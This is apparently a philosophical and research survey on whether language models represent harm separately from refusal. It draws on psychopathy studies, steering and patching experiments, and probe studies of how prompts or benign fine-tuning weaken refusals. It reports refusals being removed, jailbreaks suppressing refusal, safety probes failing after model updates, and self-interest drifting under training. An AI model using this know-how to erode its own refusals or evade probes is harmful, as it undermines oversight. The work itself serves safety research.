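Psychopathy, a personality disorder whose features include shallow emotion and lack of remorse, raises the same question. Cima and colleagues compared 14 psychopathic offenders at a Dutch forensic clinic with 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. The men read 21 dilemmas, some about harming one person to save several others, and answered yes or no to questions like "Would you do it?" All three groups said yes more often when the harm was impersonal, such as flipping a switch, than when it required physical contact. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups. The groups also scored similarly when asked how important it is to do things like keep promises and refrain from stealing.

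These results only weakly support the title's claim that psychopaths know right from wrong. The psychopathic group had 14 people, so one changed answer shifts its average on a dilemma by 7 percentage points, and the study could easily miss a real difference. On four of the 11 dilemmas about harming someone up close for other people's benefit, the psychopathic group said yes 20 to 40 percentage points more often. The question "Would you do it?" is also about action, which is supposed to differ from judgement in psychopaths. Studies that ask about both action and judgement give a clearer result. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, researchers have linked psychopathy to choosing to sacrifice one person for several, but not to judging that this is right.

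Another test asks people to separate moral wrongs, such as hitting a waiter, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant. A moral wrong is supposed to stay wrong even if someone in authority permits it. In a small early study, James Blair found that adult psychopaths treated breaches of convention as moral wrongs too. They might not have grasped the difference, or might have condemned everything to make a good impression.

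To reduce the second possibility, Aharoni and colleagues, in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), told 109 offenders that half the acts belonged in each category. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders sorted the acts, but higher scores on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist predicted worse sorting. *Psychopaths and blame* objects that revealing the even split made the task easier, because intelligent people could work out the categories from how others use the words. Intelligence explained 54% of the variance in responses.

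Standard dilemmas may also leave out the cases where emotion matters most. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* tested the two kinds of judgement separately and found that psychopathic traits affected those about causing fear.

Some people with psychopathy judge acts wrong much as others do but care much less, which counts against a strong form of internalism. However, a lack of feeling also seems to alter some judgements. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked people with different levels of psychopathy either whether they personally found an act acceptable or whether society would. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's, so the "inverted commas" reading can't be the whole explanation. Many internalists would say that these studies can't refute their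 view, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If so, the studies can't help to establish the second premise either.

### Learning a concept from outside

Some philosophers would defend the first premise by arguing that nobody can separate the evaluation in a concept like "harmful" from the description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* characterises thick concepts as combining evaluation with non-evaluative description. "Cruel" and "courageous" are standard examples. A thin concept like "wrong" evaluates an act without describing it. "Harmful" seems to be thick, since calling an act harmful usually criticises it and also conveys that it leaves someone worse off.

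John McDowell asks us to imagine an outsider learning a word like "courageous" in a close-knit community. If we could separate description from evaluation, the outsider could learn the description alone and predict which new acts would be called courageous, without trying to understand why the community admires them. McDowell thinks this is impossible, because the acts need not have anything in common that someone could recognise without understanding what the admiration is for.

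Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, agree that we can't identify courageous acts without making some evaluations, but they deny that this prevents us from analysing the concept into simpler parts. On their analysis, an act is courageous if it is good because the person accepts harm, or a risk of harm, for the sake of something that matters more. The Spartans' stand at Thermopylae was courageous because preserving Greek civilisation mattered more than their deaths, whereas resisting a robber who demands "a nickel or your life" is foolhardy. To tell the two apart, an outsider has to evaluate the goals but not the acts themselves.

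Elstein and Hurka treat cruelty in the same way. Hilary Putnam had objected that cruelty can't just be causing great pain. Surgeons before anaesthesia caused great pain without being cruel, and it may be very cruel to lead a talented young person into wasting that talent, even if they never suffer. Elstein and Hurka answer that cruelty is causing something bad out of a desire for it or indifference to it. The surgeons had neither attitude, and losing a great talent is bad even if it doesn't hurt.

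We can analyse "harmful" similarly, as "bad because it deprives someone of something good for them". A model that counted only injuries and lost money would miss some harms, such as the publication of someone's private letters. To predict these, it would have to learn that people value privacy, but it could learn this as a fact about people without being against acts that violate privacy. The indifferent model would then have the part of the concept that evaluates what is good for people, but lack the part that evaluates the whole act as bad.

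If the indifferent model sorted new requests as well as careful human judges do, this would show that predicting which requests count as harmful doesn't require a tendency to refuse them. That result would fit Elstein and Hurka's analysis well, but it wouldn't refute McDowell. He says the outsider need not share the community's admiration, only try to make sense of it, and a language model is trained on many explanations of why people object to harm. McDowell could also say that the model predicts how others apply a concept it doesn't have, much as an anthropologist might predict what a community will call taboo.

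A better test of McDowell's claim would use a filter that had no chance to learn why people care about harm. Developers could train it only on neutral descriptions of acts, each labelled "harmful" or "harmless", with every mention of feelings, values and reasons removed. If it sorted unfamiliar kinds of act as well as a model trained on ordinary text, that would be strong evidence against McDowell's claim. If it did worse, he might be right, or the filter might have learned too little about the world.

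## Whether current models carry separate signals for harm and for refusal

The indifferent model, which calls requests harmful but never declines them, is hypothetical, but researchers have looked for separate internal signals for harm and for refusal in real models. They mostly study open-weight models, which anyone can download, because recording activations requires access to the network. Most of the models they study are much smaller than those behind the leading assistants.

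### Two positions in the prompt

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes separate activations at each one. After the user's request, the software adds a few tokens to mark where the model's reply should begin. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

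Zhao and colleagues started with harmful requests that a model refused and harmless ones that it accepted. At both positions, the activations for these two kinds of request form separate clusters, but the clusters could reflect either harm or refusal. To distinguish the two, they looked at the model's mistakes, where it accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one, and checked which cluster the activations tended to be nearer to.

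| Kind of request | At the request's last token | At the prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Nearer to the refused harmful requests | Nearer to the accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Nearer to the accepted harmless requests | Nearer to the refused harmful requests |

The activations group by harmfulness at the earlier position and by refusal at the later one. This fits the representationalist view that a state can represent harm even when the model complies. A dispositionalist can reply that a cluster of activations is not a response, so it doesn't yet show what the model classifies as harmful.

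The mistakes also count against the single-threshold rule, because no single threshold would make a model both accept requests it counts as harmful and refuse requests it counts as harmless. Suppose the lock-picking model counts anything scoring above 4 as harmful. A refusal threshold of 6 produces only the first kind of mistake, and a threshold of 2 produces only the second. Random variation near the boundary could explain some of the mistakes, but something besides the harm score probably also affects refusals, such as an alarming word in an innocent question.

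### A question that reverses the answers

Subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average activation on harmful ones gives a harm direction at the request's last token and a refusal direction at the prompt's last token. Steering the model along either direction makes it refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the two directions do different things.

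Models normally agree to harmless requests and say no to harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues designed the reply inversion task so that harm and refusal call for opposite words. For example, they tell the model that a user wants to make a cake and ask whether this could cause harm. The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't, so a harmful request calls for "Certainly". The researchers then steer the model and see whether its answer changes.

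| Request | Without steering | After changing the harm signal | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (harm direction added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (harm direction subtracted) | "No" |

The harm direction gives the clearer result. Adding it makes the model refuse an ordinary request, but when the model is asked whether the request is harmful, adding it makes the model answer "Certainly". A direction that only triggered words of refusal would have produced "No" in both cases. The harm direction therefore passes a small version of the test of whether a signal affects several different kinds of decision.

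The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it tends to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm. In the cake example the answer was already "No", so a push towards "No" would leave it unchanged whatever happened to the judgement. In the bomb example the answer changed to "No", which taken literally means that making a bomb could not cause harm. If "No" is instead only a refusal, the answer is not evidence of the model's judgement.

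A forum commenter, jamies, raised a related objection. The "refusal rate" plotted for this task is the share of "No" answers, but jamies argued that a model that says "No" has answered the question, whereas a true refusal would be declining to answer. The experiment might therefore even undermine the claim that the refusal direction produces refusals. Zhao replied that the name "refusal direction" describes the direction's effect, which is to elicit words that convey refusal in a given context. This may be shallower than declining to answer, and Zhao left open whether models represent declining as such. Without the instruction to answer "No" or "Certainly", Zhao expected the steered model to sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No".

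This reply weakens the claim about refusal more than the claim about harm. By Ward's standard, a state that can only cause the model to produce certain words is a trigger and does not represent refusing. But the harm direction affects both what the model says about harm and whether it helps. This is evidence that the harm concept differs from the disposition to refuse. A dispositionalist who defines the concept by many kinds of response can accept this as readily as a representationalist can.

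### What the refusal signal in OLMo-3 depends on

Steering shows the effects of changing a signal, but not what the signal depends on without that intervention. Reblitz-Richardson studied that dependence in OLMo-3 using activation patching on pairs of similarly worded requests. One pair contains a harmful request for help embezzling an employer's funds and a harmless request for help managing them honestly.

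Copying activations from one request's run into its twin's run moves the model along its refusal direction and along a judgement direction. The judgement direction separates activations that precede approving moral verdicts from those that precede disapproving ones. Reblitz-Richardson then copied only the part of the activations that lies in a moral subspace, a set of directions along which morally loaded texts differ from neutral ones. The table shows how much of the full effect each of these smaller patches reproduced.

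| Directions included in the patch | Share of the effect on judgement | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Adding more moral directions to the patch kept increasing its effect on moral judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off after the third. Random directions had almost no effect on either. Patching only a single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, at least as much as patching all 16 moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm, while moral judgement draws on a wider range of moral content.

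The harm direction accounts for only about a third of the effect, so much of what moves the refusal signal remains unidentified. The rest could include the topic of the request, its wording, or aspects of harm that a single direction doesn't capture.

The experiment used 42 pairs, 23 from a first run and 19 from a replication. With 16 directions, the 95% interval for refusal runs from 0.13 to 0.41, well below the estimate of 0.66 for judgement. But the judgement estimate is also uncertain, and the paper gives no interval for the difference between judgement and refusal in each row. In a similar comparison, judgement exceeded refusal by 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39. Because that interval includes zero, it would take about 140 pairs to settle whether there is a difference. The replication adds no evidence about judgement, because both runs share the same judgement data.

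"Refusal" in this experiment also means a position along the refusal direction, not an actual refusal. In a related test, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the requests with the most harmful intent, which left few refusals to study.

Another result suggests that judgement and refusal are not fully independent in OLMo-3. The model normally refused 62 of 100 harmful requests. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the judgement direction from the model's activations, it refused the same 62 requests and 12 more. Moral judgement may influence refusals, or the judgement direction may merely lie close to other parts of the refusal mechanism.

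A functionalist expects one harm state to contribute to both verdicts and refusals, as it does in the lock-picking model. If OLMo-3's verdicts and refusals depend on largely different information, it may have no single state that plays this role. That result would also fit externalism about moral motivation, since much of what shapes the model's moral judgement seems to have little effect on its refusal signal.

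### Other models

In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, patching the moral subspace at layer 12 reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement. Patching the harm direction alone reproduced 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on broad moral content, much as judgement does, so one state could fill the functionalist's whole role more easily in Llama than in OLMo-3.

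This contrast between the two models partly reflects the choice of layer. At layer 12, OLMo-3's figures are 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement, much closer together than those in the table. The paper gives no sample size for the Llama comparison. Qwen2.5-7B falls between the two models. Its refusal figure is 0.54, against 0.38 for harm alone, but with 19 pairs the gap between refusal and judgement was too uncertain to classify the model.

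Researchers can remove refusals from OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 with little effect on moral judgement, whereas doing so makes Llama-3.1's moral judgement noticeably worse.

Reblitz-Richardson also tried reply inversion. Adding a harm direction reversed 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But the Llama result failed a stricter test, which compared the harm direction with random directions of the same strength. This comparison matters because any large enough push might change the answers by disrupting the model. In the stricter test, the harm direction reversed none of Llama's answers and pushed them towards "safe". The evidence that this direction affects judgement therefore comes from Qwen.

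Harm and refusal may also be connected through a model's written reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B reasons in writing before it answers. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted text into this reasoning that called a harmless request harmful, the model refused in 7 of 7 cases. However, the paper's example of the inserted text also recommends declining, so either the claim about harm or the recommendation might have caused the refusals.

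### How far apart the directions are

If models used a single signal for harm and refusal, we might expect the two directions to coincide, with a cosine of 1. Published cosines vary widely. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2, while *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* reports a much higher one.

 That 2026 paper gives cosines between 0.76 and 0.97 of the highest attainable value, and treats harm and refusal as approximately one dimension.

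Some of this variation comes from which layer researchers measure. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the harm and refusal directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Their cosine similarity peaked around layer 12 and was close to zero at layer 27. Reblitz-Richardson's finding that Llama's refusal depends on broad moral content also comes from layer 12, so that result might be different at a layer where the two directions have separated.

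The examples matter too. Suppose that being harmful adds a step **h** to a request's activations and being refused adds a step **r**, and that these steps are equally long and perpendicular. If a model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests and 2 of 100 harmless ones, the average differences are

harmful − harmless = **h** + 0.96**r**

refused − accepted = 0.96**h** + **r**

The cosine between the harm and refusal directions is (2 × 0.96)/(1 + 0.96²), or about 0.999, even though the underlying signals are perpendicular. If the model instead refused 80 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones, the cosine would be 0.88. It would fall to 0 only if the model refused harmful and harmless requests equally often. A high cosine may therefore only mean that the model rarely makes mistakes. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.977 at the request's last token, but called the result "close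 to tautological" because the two sets of examples overlapped.

A low cosine can also mislead. Chua and colleagues computed the harm and refusal directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and changed only the token at which they recorded the activations, so the low cosine might only mean that the network encodes the same information differently at different tokens. One of their results makes that explanation less likely, at least in late layers. At layer 27, the harm direction from the prompt was close to a harm direction found in the model's activations as it wrote its reply, and both were nearly perpendicular to the refusal directions.

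The exact angle between the harm and refusal directions also means little, because models that behave identically can have different angles. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that, under standard assumptions, if two models always give the same output scores, an invertible affine map turns one model's final-layer activations into the other's. Such a map can stretch, rotate, shear and shift the activations. Suppose harm lies along (1, 0) and refusal along (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. The map (x, y) → (x + y, y) leaves harm at (1, 0) but moves refusal to (1, 1), which raises the cosine to about 0.71. Adjusting the weights that turn activations into output scores would keep the model's behavior the same.

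This resembles Davidson's comparison with the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales, which are also related by an affine map. Those who deny there is a fact of the matter can say that the angle is a feature of the description, not of anything the model believes. But no invertible map can merge two distinct directions into one, so it is better to ask whether harm and refusal vary along the same line than how close they are to perpendicular.

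### What a harm direction might be tracking

Zhao and colleagues built a classifier, Latent Guard, from the harm clusters. On persuasive harmful requests that Qwen2 had complied with, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe requests. Qwen2's activations therefore often contained information about harm that researchers could decode but that had not led the model to refuse. The steering experiments are better evidence that the model uses such information, although strong steering may put the network into a state it would never reach on its own.

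Failing to decode something is also weak evidence that it is absent. Reblitz-Richardson checked how strongly known moral directions showed up in the moral subspace at the point where OLMo-3 begins its reply. These directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 0.557 that random directions can reach. A low score for refusal at that point therefore could not show that refusal lacks moral content.

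The harm direction may partly track how openly a request states its purpose. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that a model's harm and refusal readings both fall when the wording is softened, even if the intent stays the same. A representationalist could treat the lower harm reading as an error, or conclude that the direction represents something closer to "openly harmful".

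Vigier, in *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*, makes the stronger claim that the refusal direction mainly follows grammar. The experiment used 20 sets of four sentences, each with a harmful command, a neutral command, a harmful statement and a neutral statement. One set contrasted bombs with candles. Across nine models, whether a sentence was a command or a statement affected the direction much more than whether its content was harmful or neutral. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how much of the variation a factor explains, with the other factors set aside, the average was 0.638 for grammar and 0.083 for harm.

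This is weak evidence about the directions other researchers use, because Vigier built the direction from pairs of reply phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", and not from requests that models refused. A second direction, built from pairs like "make a bomb" and "make a candle", also followed grammar. But Vigier chose the direction along which the differences between the pairs varied most, which need not be the direction they had in common. In OLMo-3, the moral direction with the most variation had almost no effect on judgement or refusal. Vigier's sentences would still be a useful control for other harm directions, since most tests use only commands.

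Models may also represent harm along several directions rather than a single one. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, whose core experiments Bryan Maruyama and Daniele Pace carried out, treats harm as a set of subcategories. During training, the directions for these subcategories occupied a shared, structured space rather than converging on one line. When the researchers used the directions to steer the finished model, those from late in pretraining had modest effects and those from post-training had much larger ones. This agrees with the earlier evidence that OLMo-3 acquires moral content before most of its refusal mechanism.

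Refusal may also involve more than one signal. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell* describes two almost perpendicular directions that control refusals for two different categories of harm in small models. One direction seems to combine detecting the category with choosing the refusal's wording, while the other mostly concerns the wording. The researchers lean towards the view that training has fused several components into refusal, but they have not yet tried to separate harm from refusal.

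A model could represent harm along several directions and still have a single concept of it. People recognise theft and poisoning by different signs and can still count both as harmful. A functionalist would count several harm concepts only if the different states led to different further conclusions.

### From two directions to two states

Separate directions show that a model's activations can vary separately with harm and with refusal. The refusal signal could therefore weaken while the harm signal stays the same, which makes Story A possible in a real network. Zhao and colleagues also report that training models to accept harmful instructions barely affects the harm signal.

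But two directions can belong to one state, like the two parts of an order in Chen's game. A single state with the content "harmful request here; decline" could have two parts that researchers can steer separately. To establish that there are two states, researchers would need to show that the network itself uses the parts separately, as in the test of several unlike decisions.

A refusal direction also differs from a refusal threshold. Suppose the refusal signal is the harm score minus the threshold. For lock-picking, it starts at 5 − 4 = 1. In Story A, the threshold rises and the signal falls to 5 − 6 = −1. In Story B, the harm score falls and the signal falls to 3 − 4 = −1. The refusal signal changes by the same amount in both stories, so researchers also have to measure the harm signal to tell them apart.

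Even an accurate harm signal doesn't show where the model's boundary between harmful and harmless requests lies. Suppose a classifier labels each request by whether its harm signal is closer to the average for a set of harmful examples or the average for a set of harmless ones. If those averages are 10 and 1, the midpoint is 5.5, and a lock-picking request with a signal of 5 counts as harmless. If the researchers choose milder harmful examples with an average of 7, the midpoint drops to 4 and the same request counts as harmful, even though the model hasn't changed.

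## What changes when prompts or training make a model refuse less

To choose between Story A and Story B, a developer has to compare a model before and after its refusals fall. Three studies from November 2026 make roughly this comparison. One varies the system prompt, one trains chat models further on harmless data, and one compares base models with their post-trained versions, though on judgements unrelated to harm.

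### The same requests under 72 system prompts

A system prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so any difference it makes comes from how the model processes its input. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 prompts in eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing, or asking the user to clarify. Some prompts were vague, some stated explicit conditions, and some also gave a rule for doubtful cases. They gave 13 models the same requests under each prompt.

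The prompts mostly changed how ready the models were to refuse. The criterion c averaged 0.553 under prompts that put answering first and 0.302 under prompts that put refusing first, and all 13 models shifted in this direction. At a d′ of 2.4, close to the study's average, this shift raises the refusal rate from 74% to 82% for harmful requests and from 4% to 7% for harmless ones. More explicit instructions also made the models readier to refuse. The average c was 0.506 under vague prompts and 0.363 under prompts with a rule for doubtful cases, while d′ hardly changed (2.36 and 2.41).

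To compare the two effects, Gupta and Tanwisuth used partial η², which measures how much of the variation a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. Prompt family had a partial η² of 0.286 for c and 0.080 for d′. The gap was larger among the ten models that received all 850 requests (0.360 and 0.063). It also appeared on 28 requests that all 13 models received, but only 8 of those were harmful, so the results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are based on very little data.

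Even the small effect on d′ may not reflect any change in how well the models tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Prompts that asked for clarification gave a lower d′ than prompts that put answering first (2.28 against 2.46), but they also raised the share of clarifying questions, which count as non-refusals, from 32% to 47%. A model that questions a would-be burglar instead of refusing therefore gets a lower d′, even if it recognizes the harm. The labels are also uncertain, because a small language model assigned them and a human rater who checked 105 agreed with 72.

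In the lock-picking model, these prompts would act through *s*, the adjustment for the system prompt, as in Story A. That is a natural reading of an instruction to answer directly, which gives no information about burglars. But c would rise just as much if every harm score fell, as Witt and colleagues showed for visual illusions. Some of the explicit prompts also told the models what to treat as grounds for refusal, and a model might apply that standard in place of its own. The study can't rule this out because it has no measure of harm apart from the refusals.

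### Training on harmless data

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured harm separately from refusal in models that had lost refusals as a side effect of further training. Llama-3.1-8B normally declines to explain how to rob a bank. They trained it briefly on each of two datasets separately, neither of which suggests that robbing banks is acceptable. After training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, the model began to set out a plan. After the same amount of training on maths word problems, it still declined.

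The researchers made 138 such versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets, and had other language models judge the answers. In 84 versions, called "weakened" below, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. One weakened version answered 92% of the harmful requests.

Before this training, Cao and colleagues had fitted probes on the original models to separate harmful from harmless requests. They fitted the probes at the request's last token and the prompt's last token, which Zhao and colleagues had linked to harm and refusal respectively. They then applied the probes unchanged to the new versions.

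A probe refitted to each version can succeed even if training has moved the distinction, so its success shows only that the information is still somewhere in the activations. A frozen probe tests whether the original way of reading the distinction still works. At the prompt's last token, the weakened versions kept a median of 0.67 of the original separation when measured with a refitted probe and 0.38 with a frozen one. Part of the apparent loss under the frozen probe was therefore information that had moved to another direction, and refitting could not recover the rest.

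"Separation" here means the difference between a probe's average scores for harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores. It is d′ computed from probe scores instead of refusals. The table gives the median share of the original separation that the new versions kept.

| What the frozen probe reads, and where | Weakened versions | Other versions |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, at the request's last token | 1.03 | 1.01 |
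| Harm, at the prompt's last token | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Length, at the request's last token | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Length, at the prompt's last token | 0.58 | 0.72 |

In all 138 versions, including 18 in which the researchers had retrained every weight, the separation at the request's last token was between 0.97 and 1.13 times its original size. At the prompt's last token, the more often a version answered harmful requests compared with its original, the less separation remained, with a rank correlation of −0.87, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering.

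A model computes the first word of its answer at the prompt's last token, so any training on answers is likely to disturb the activations there. To estimate that disturbance, Cao and colleagues fitted a control probe for whether a request was longer than was typical of its class, which has nothing to do with harm. This length probe's separation also fell, so a loss at this position isn't in itself evidence about harm or refusal. But the harm probe kept more of its separation than the length probe in versions whose refusals survived, and much less in versions whose refusals weakened. In all eight models, every version with weakened refusals kept less harm separation than every other version of the same model. The same was true of length separation in only two models.

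Individual requests also fit this pattern. On a scale where the original model averages 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones, the harmful requests that the weakened versions answered had a median of 0.95 at the request's last token and 0.39 at the prompt's last token. This resembles Story A, in that the models still register harm where the request ends, but much less of that signal reaches the point where the answer begins.

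The change at the prompt's last token also came early. In versions that ended up weakened, the median separation there had dropped to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, when the rate of answering harmful requests had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 percentage points. This timing is consistent with the change causing the loss of refusals, but the researchers only read the activations and did not alter them, and they make no claim about causes.

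One result fits neither explanation. Under both, the refusal signal falls by the same amount for every request, so a model should first start helping with the harmful requests whose signal was weakest before. Cao and colleagues tested this with AUROC, here the probability that the original model's reading ranks a request the changed model still refuses above one it now answers. The values ranged from 0.45 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. A single threshold moving along a stable score therefore describes these models poorly, unless the probe's readings are too coarse to rank harmful requests against each other.

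### Perfect marks on easy requests

The separation measure doesn't show that the concept stayed the same and only the disposition changed, because it would have given the same result in Story B. Suppose that in the original lock-picking model, clearly harmful requests score 9 on average and clearly harmless ones score 1, with a standard deviation of 1, so the separation is 8. In Story B, training lowers the averages to 7 and −1, and the separation is still 8. A probe with its cut-off fixed at 4 still sorts all the clear cases correctly, but lock-picking has dropped from 5 to 3, below the cut-off, so it no longer counts as harmful.

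The scores themselves are more informative than the distance between them. Under Story B, the average for clearly harmful requests would fall from 1 to 0.75 on the scale from 0 to 1. The requests that the weakened versions answered stayed at 0.95, which counts against a uniform fall of that size but not against a fall confined to the middle of the range. Training could lower the scores for lock-picking tutorials without affecting those for bombs or bread recipes, and neither the averages nor the separation would show this change.

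Cao and colleagues' main test contains few requests from that middle range. The harmful requests come from two standard collections of plainly harmful requests, and the harmless ones come from collections of everyday instructions. The original probes, applied at the request's last token, ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 99.8% of the time. This is so close to the maximum that hardly any errors are left that could become more or less common.

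Part of this success came from the choice of sources. On requests from collections that the probes had not seen, AUROC in the original models fell to between 0.83 and 0.96 against ordinary requests, and to between 0.67 and 0.93 against harmless requests designed to look harmful. The separation at the request's last token also survived less well on the unseen collections. The weakened versions kept a median of 0.84 between harmful and ordinary requests, and the others 0.94. On XSTest, which contrasts safe questions that sound alarming with unsafe ones, the medians were 0.96 for the weakened versions and 0.99 for the others, but the weakened versions of Ministral-8B kept only 0.80. Noisier scores could explain these small losses as well as a moved boundary could, but "intact" is still too strong a word for requests outside the main test.

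A probe can also keep ranking prompts well while flagging many more harmless ones at a fixed cut-off. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied probes that flag harmful prompts for a deployed model. They set each probe's cut-off to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probe or its cut-off. Across 16 public updates, AUROC, which measures ranking, never changed by more than 0.0058, but in the worst case the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. An update can shift activations for reasons unrelated to harm, and some of that shift will change a frozen probe's scores, so the rise doesn't show that the model itself came to classify more prompts as harmful.

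*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern after training on harmful examples, with the ranking mostly preserved but the scores moved past the cut-off. It also reports that base models without any safety training separate the requests almost as well. The ability to rank clear cases therefore seems to come from pretraining, and a model could keep it through many shifts in its boundary.

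Researchers often leave out borderline requests on purpose. For example, *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) tests models on 296 clearly harmful requests from a pool of 390 and omits 29 that have both harmful and legitimate uses. This is sensible for a study of whether models refuse what they should, but a modest change in the standard for harm would show first among the omitted requests. When *CourtGuard* (2026) relabelled a safety dataset under a different rubric, the labels that changed were mainly for borderline cases, such as answers that stated hazardous facts in a neutral tone.

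Adding borderline requests means there is again no agreed answer to score a probe against. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators reviewed prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset used to train safety classifiers. They judged 15.2% of the prompts labeled safe to be harmful, and 12.3% of those labeled harmful to be safe. Comparing two versions of one model avoids this problem, since the comparison only needs to show that the scores have changed.

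### Activations that moved

In Cao and colleagues' experiment, training moved the weakened versions' activations at the request's last token by a median of 0.54 times the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, and by up to 1.50 times. In the other versions, the median was 0.31 times that distance.

A probe can miss such a movement because it measures position along only one line. Suppose the activations for harmless requests lie at (0, 0), those for harmful requests at (1, 0), and the probe's score is the first coordinate. If training adds 0.54 to the second coordinate of every activation, they all move by more than half the distance between the two groups, but their probe scores stay the same.

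If the later layers don't use the second coordinate, the harm state is the same for every practical purpose. If some of them do, and it affects whether the model flags a page or warns a reader, the state now has different effects, and a functionalist would want to know about them before calling it the same concept. A representationalist can say that one way of reading the state still works, but that is a weaker claim than saying the state itself has survived.

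### What a model represents and what it answers

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) examines whether post-training changes what a model represents or how the model turns that into an answer. It uses two judgements with known right answers, neither of them about harm: whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, and whether a statement is true. For each, Laubrock compared what probes could read from the activations with the model's answers, in six base models and their post-trained versions.

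For authorship, probes separated the two kinds of text well but the models' answers did not, and post-training lowered the answers' d′ by 0.34 on average. Post-training did improve answers about negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". In the base Apertus 1.5 model, a probe separated true negated statements from false ones perfectly, while the model's own answers tended to favour the false ones (d′ = −0.88). After supervised fine-tuning, the answers' d′ rose to 4.54, the highest value the test could register.

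To locate the change, Laubrock ran two versions of a model on the same prompt and patched activations from one into the other. From roughly the middle layers onward, copying activations at the positions after the text carried over most or all of the change in the answers, while copying those at the text itself carried over little or none. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' finding that the model's interpretation of the request remains while the activations just before the answer change.

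The result was different in the earlier layers. For negated statements in OLMo 2, copying only the statement's activations at layer 12 from the fine-tuned version into the base version produced 82% of the improvement. The base version's later layers could already use the new activations correctly, which means that much of what training changed was the representation of the statement. In three other models, the same step produced at most 19% to 45% of the improvement, depending on the model.

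Laubrock's truth probes did not reveal this change. They sorted the negated statements without error both before and after training, partly because they read activations at the end of the prompt rather than at the statement. He did detect a change when he fitted another probe to simple statements without "not" and applied it to the negated ones. In the base version of OLMo 2, this probe tended to rank false negated statements above true ones (d′ = −1.28), but after fine-tuning it usually ranked the true ones higher (d′ = 0.69). The corresponding test for harm would fit a probe to clear cases and apply it to the disputed ones.

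Internal readings can also change. Cao and colleagues cite evidence that some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, lower the harm reading, whereas others only suppress the refusal. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a model on data with an increasing share of harmful examples and measured how self-interested it became. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, its self-interest hardly changed until 90% of the data was harmful. With the reasoning switched off, both its answers and its internal readings drifted steadily as the share rose. The study measured self-interest rather than harm, but it gives a reason not to infer stable internal readings from stable behaviour.

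### Training on relabelled and borderline cases

Cao and colleagues' result may not carry over to the kind of training in Stories A and B. Harmless training data gives a model no reason to stop classifying bank robbery as harmful, but rewarding a model for helping with lock-picking could teach it that lock-picking isn't harmful.

The closest experiment to relabelling is again about authorship. Laubrock trained the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 judgements of who had written a news article. In one condition the labels were correct, in another they followed a stereotype by marking the more formal articles "AI" regardless of who had written them, and in a third they were random. The table shows the d′ of the trained models' answers.

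| Texts in the test | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New articles of the same kind | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Local newspaper articles | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Short chat messages | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 |

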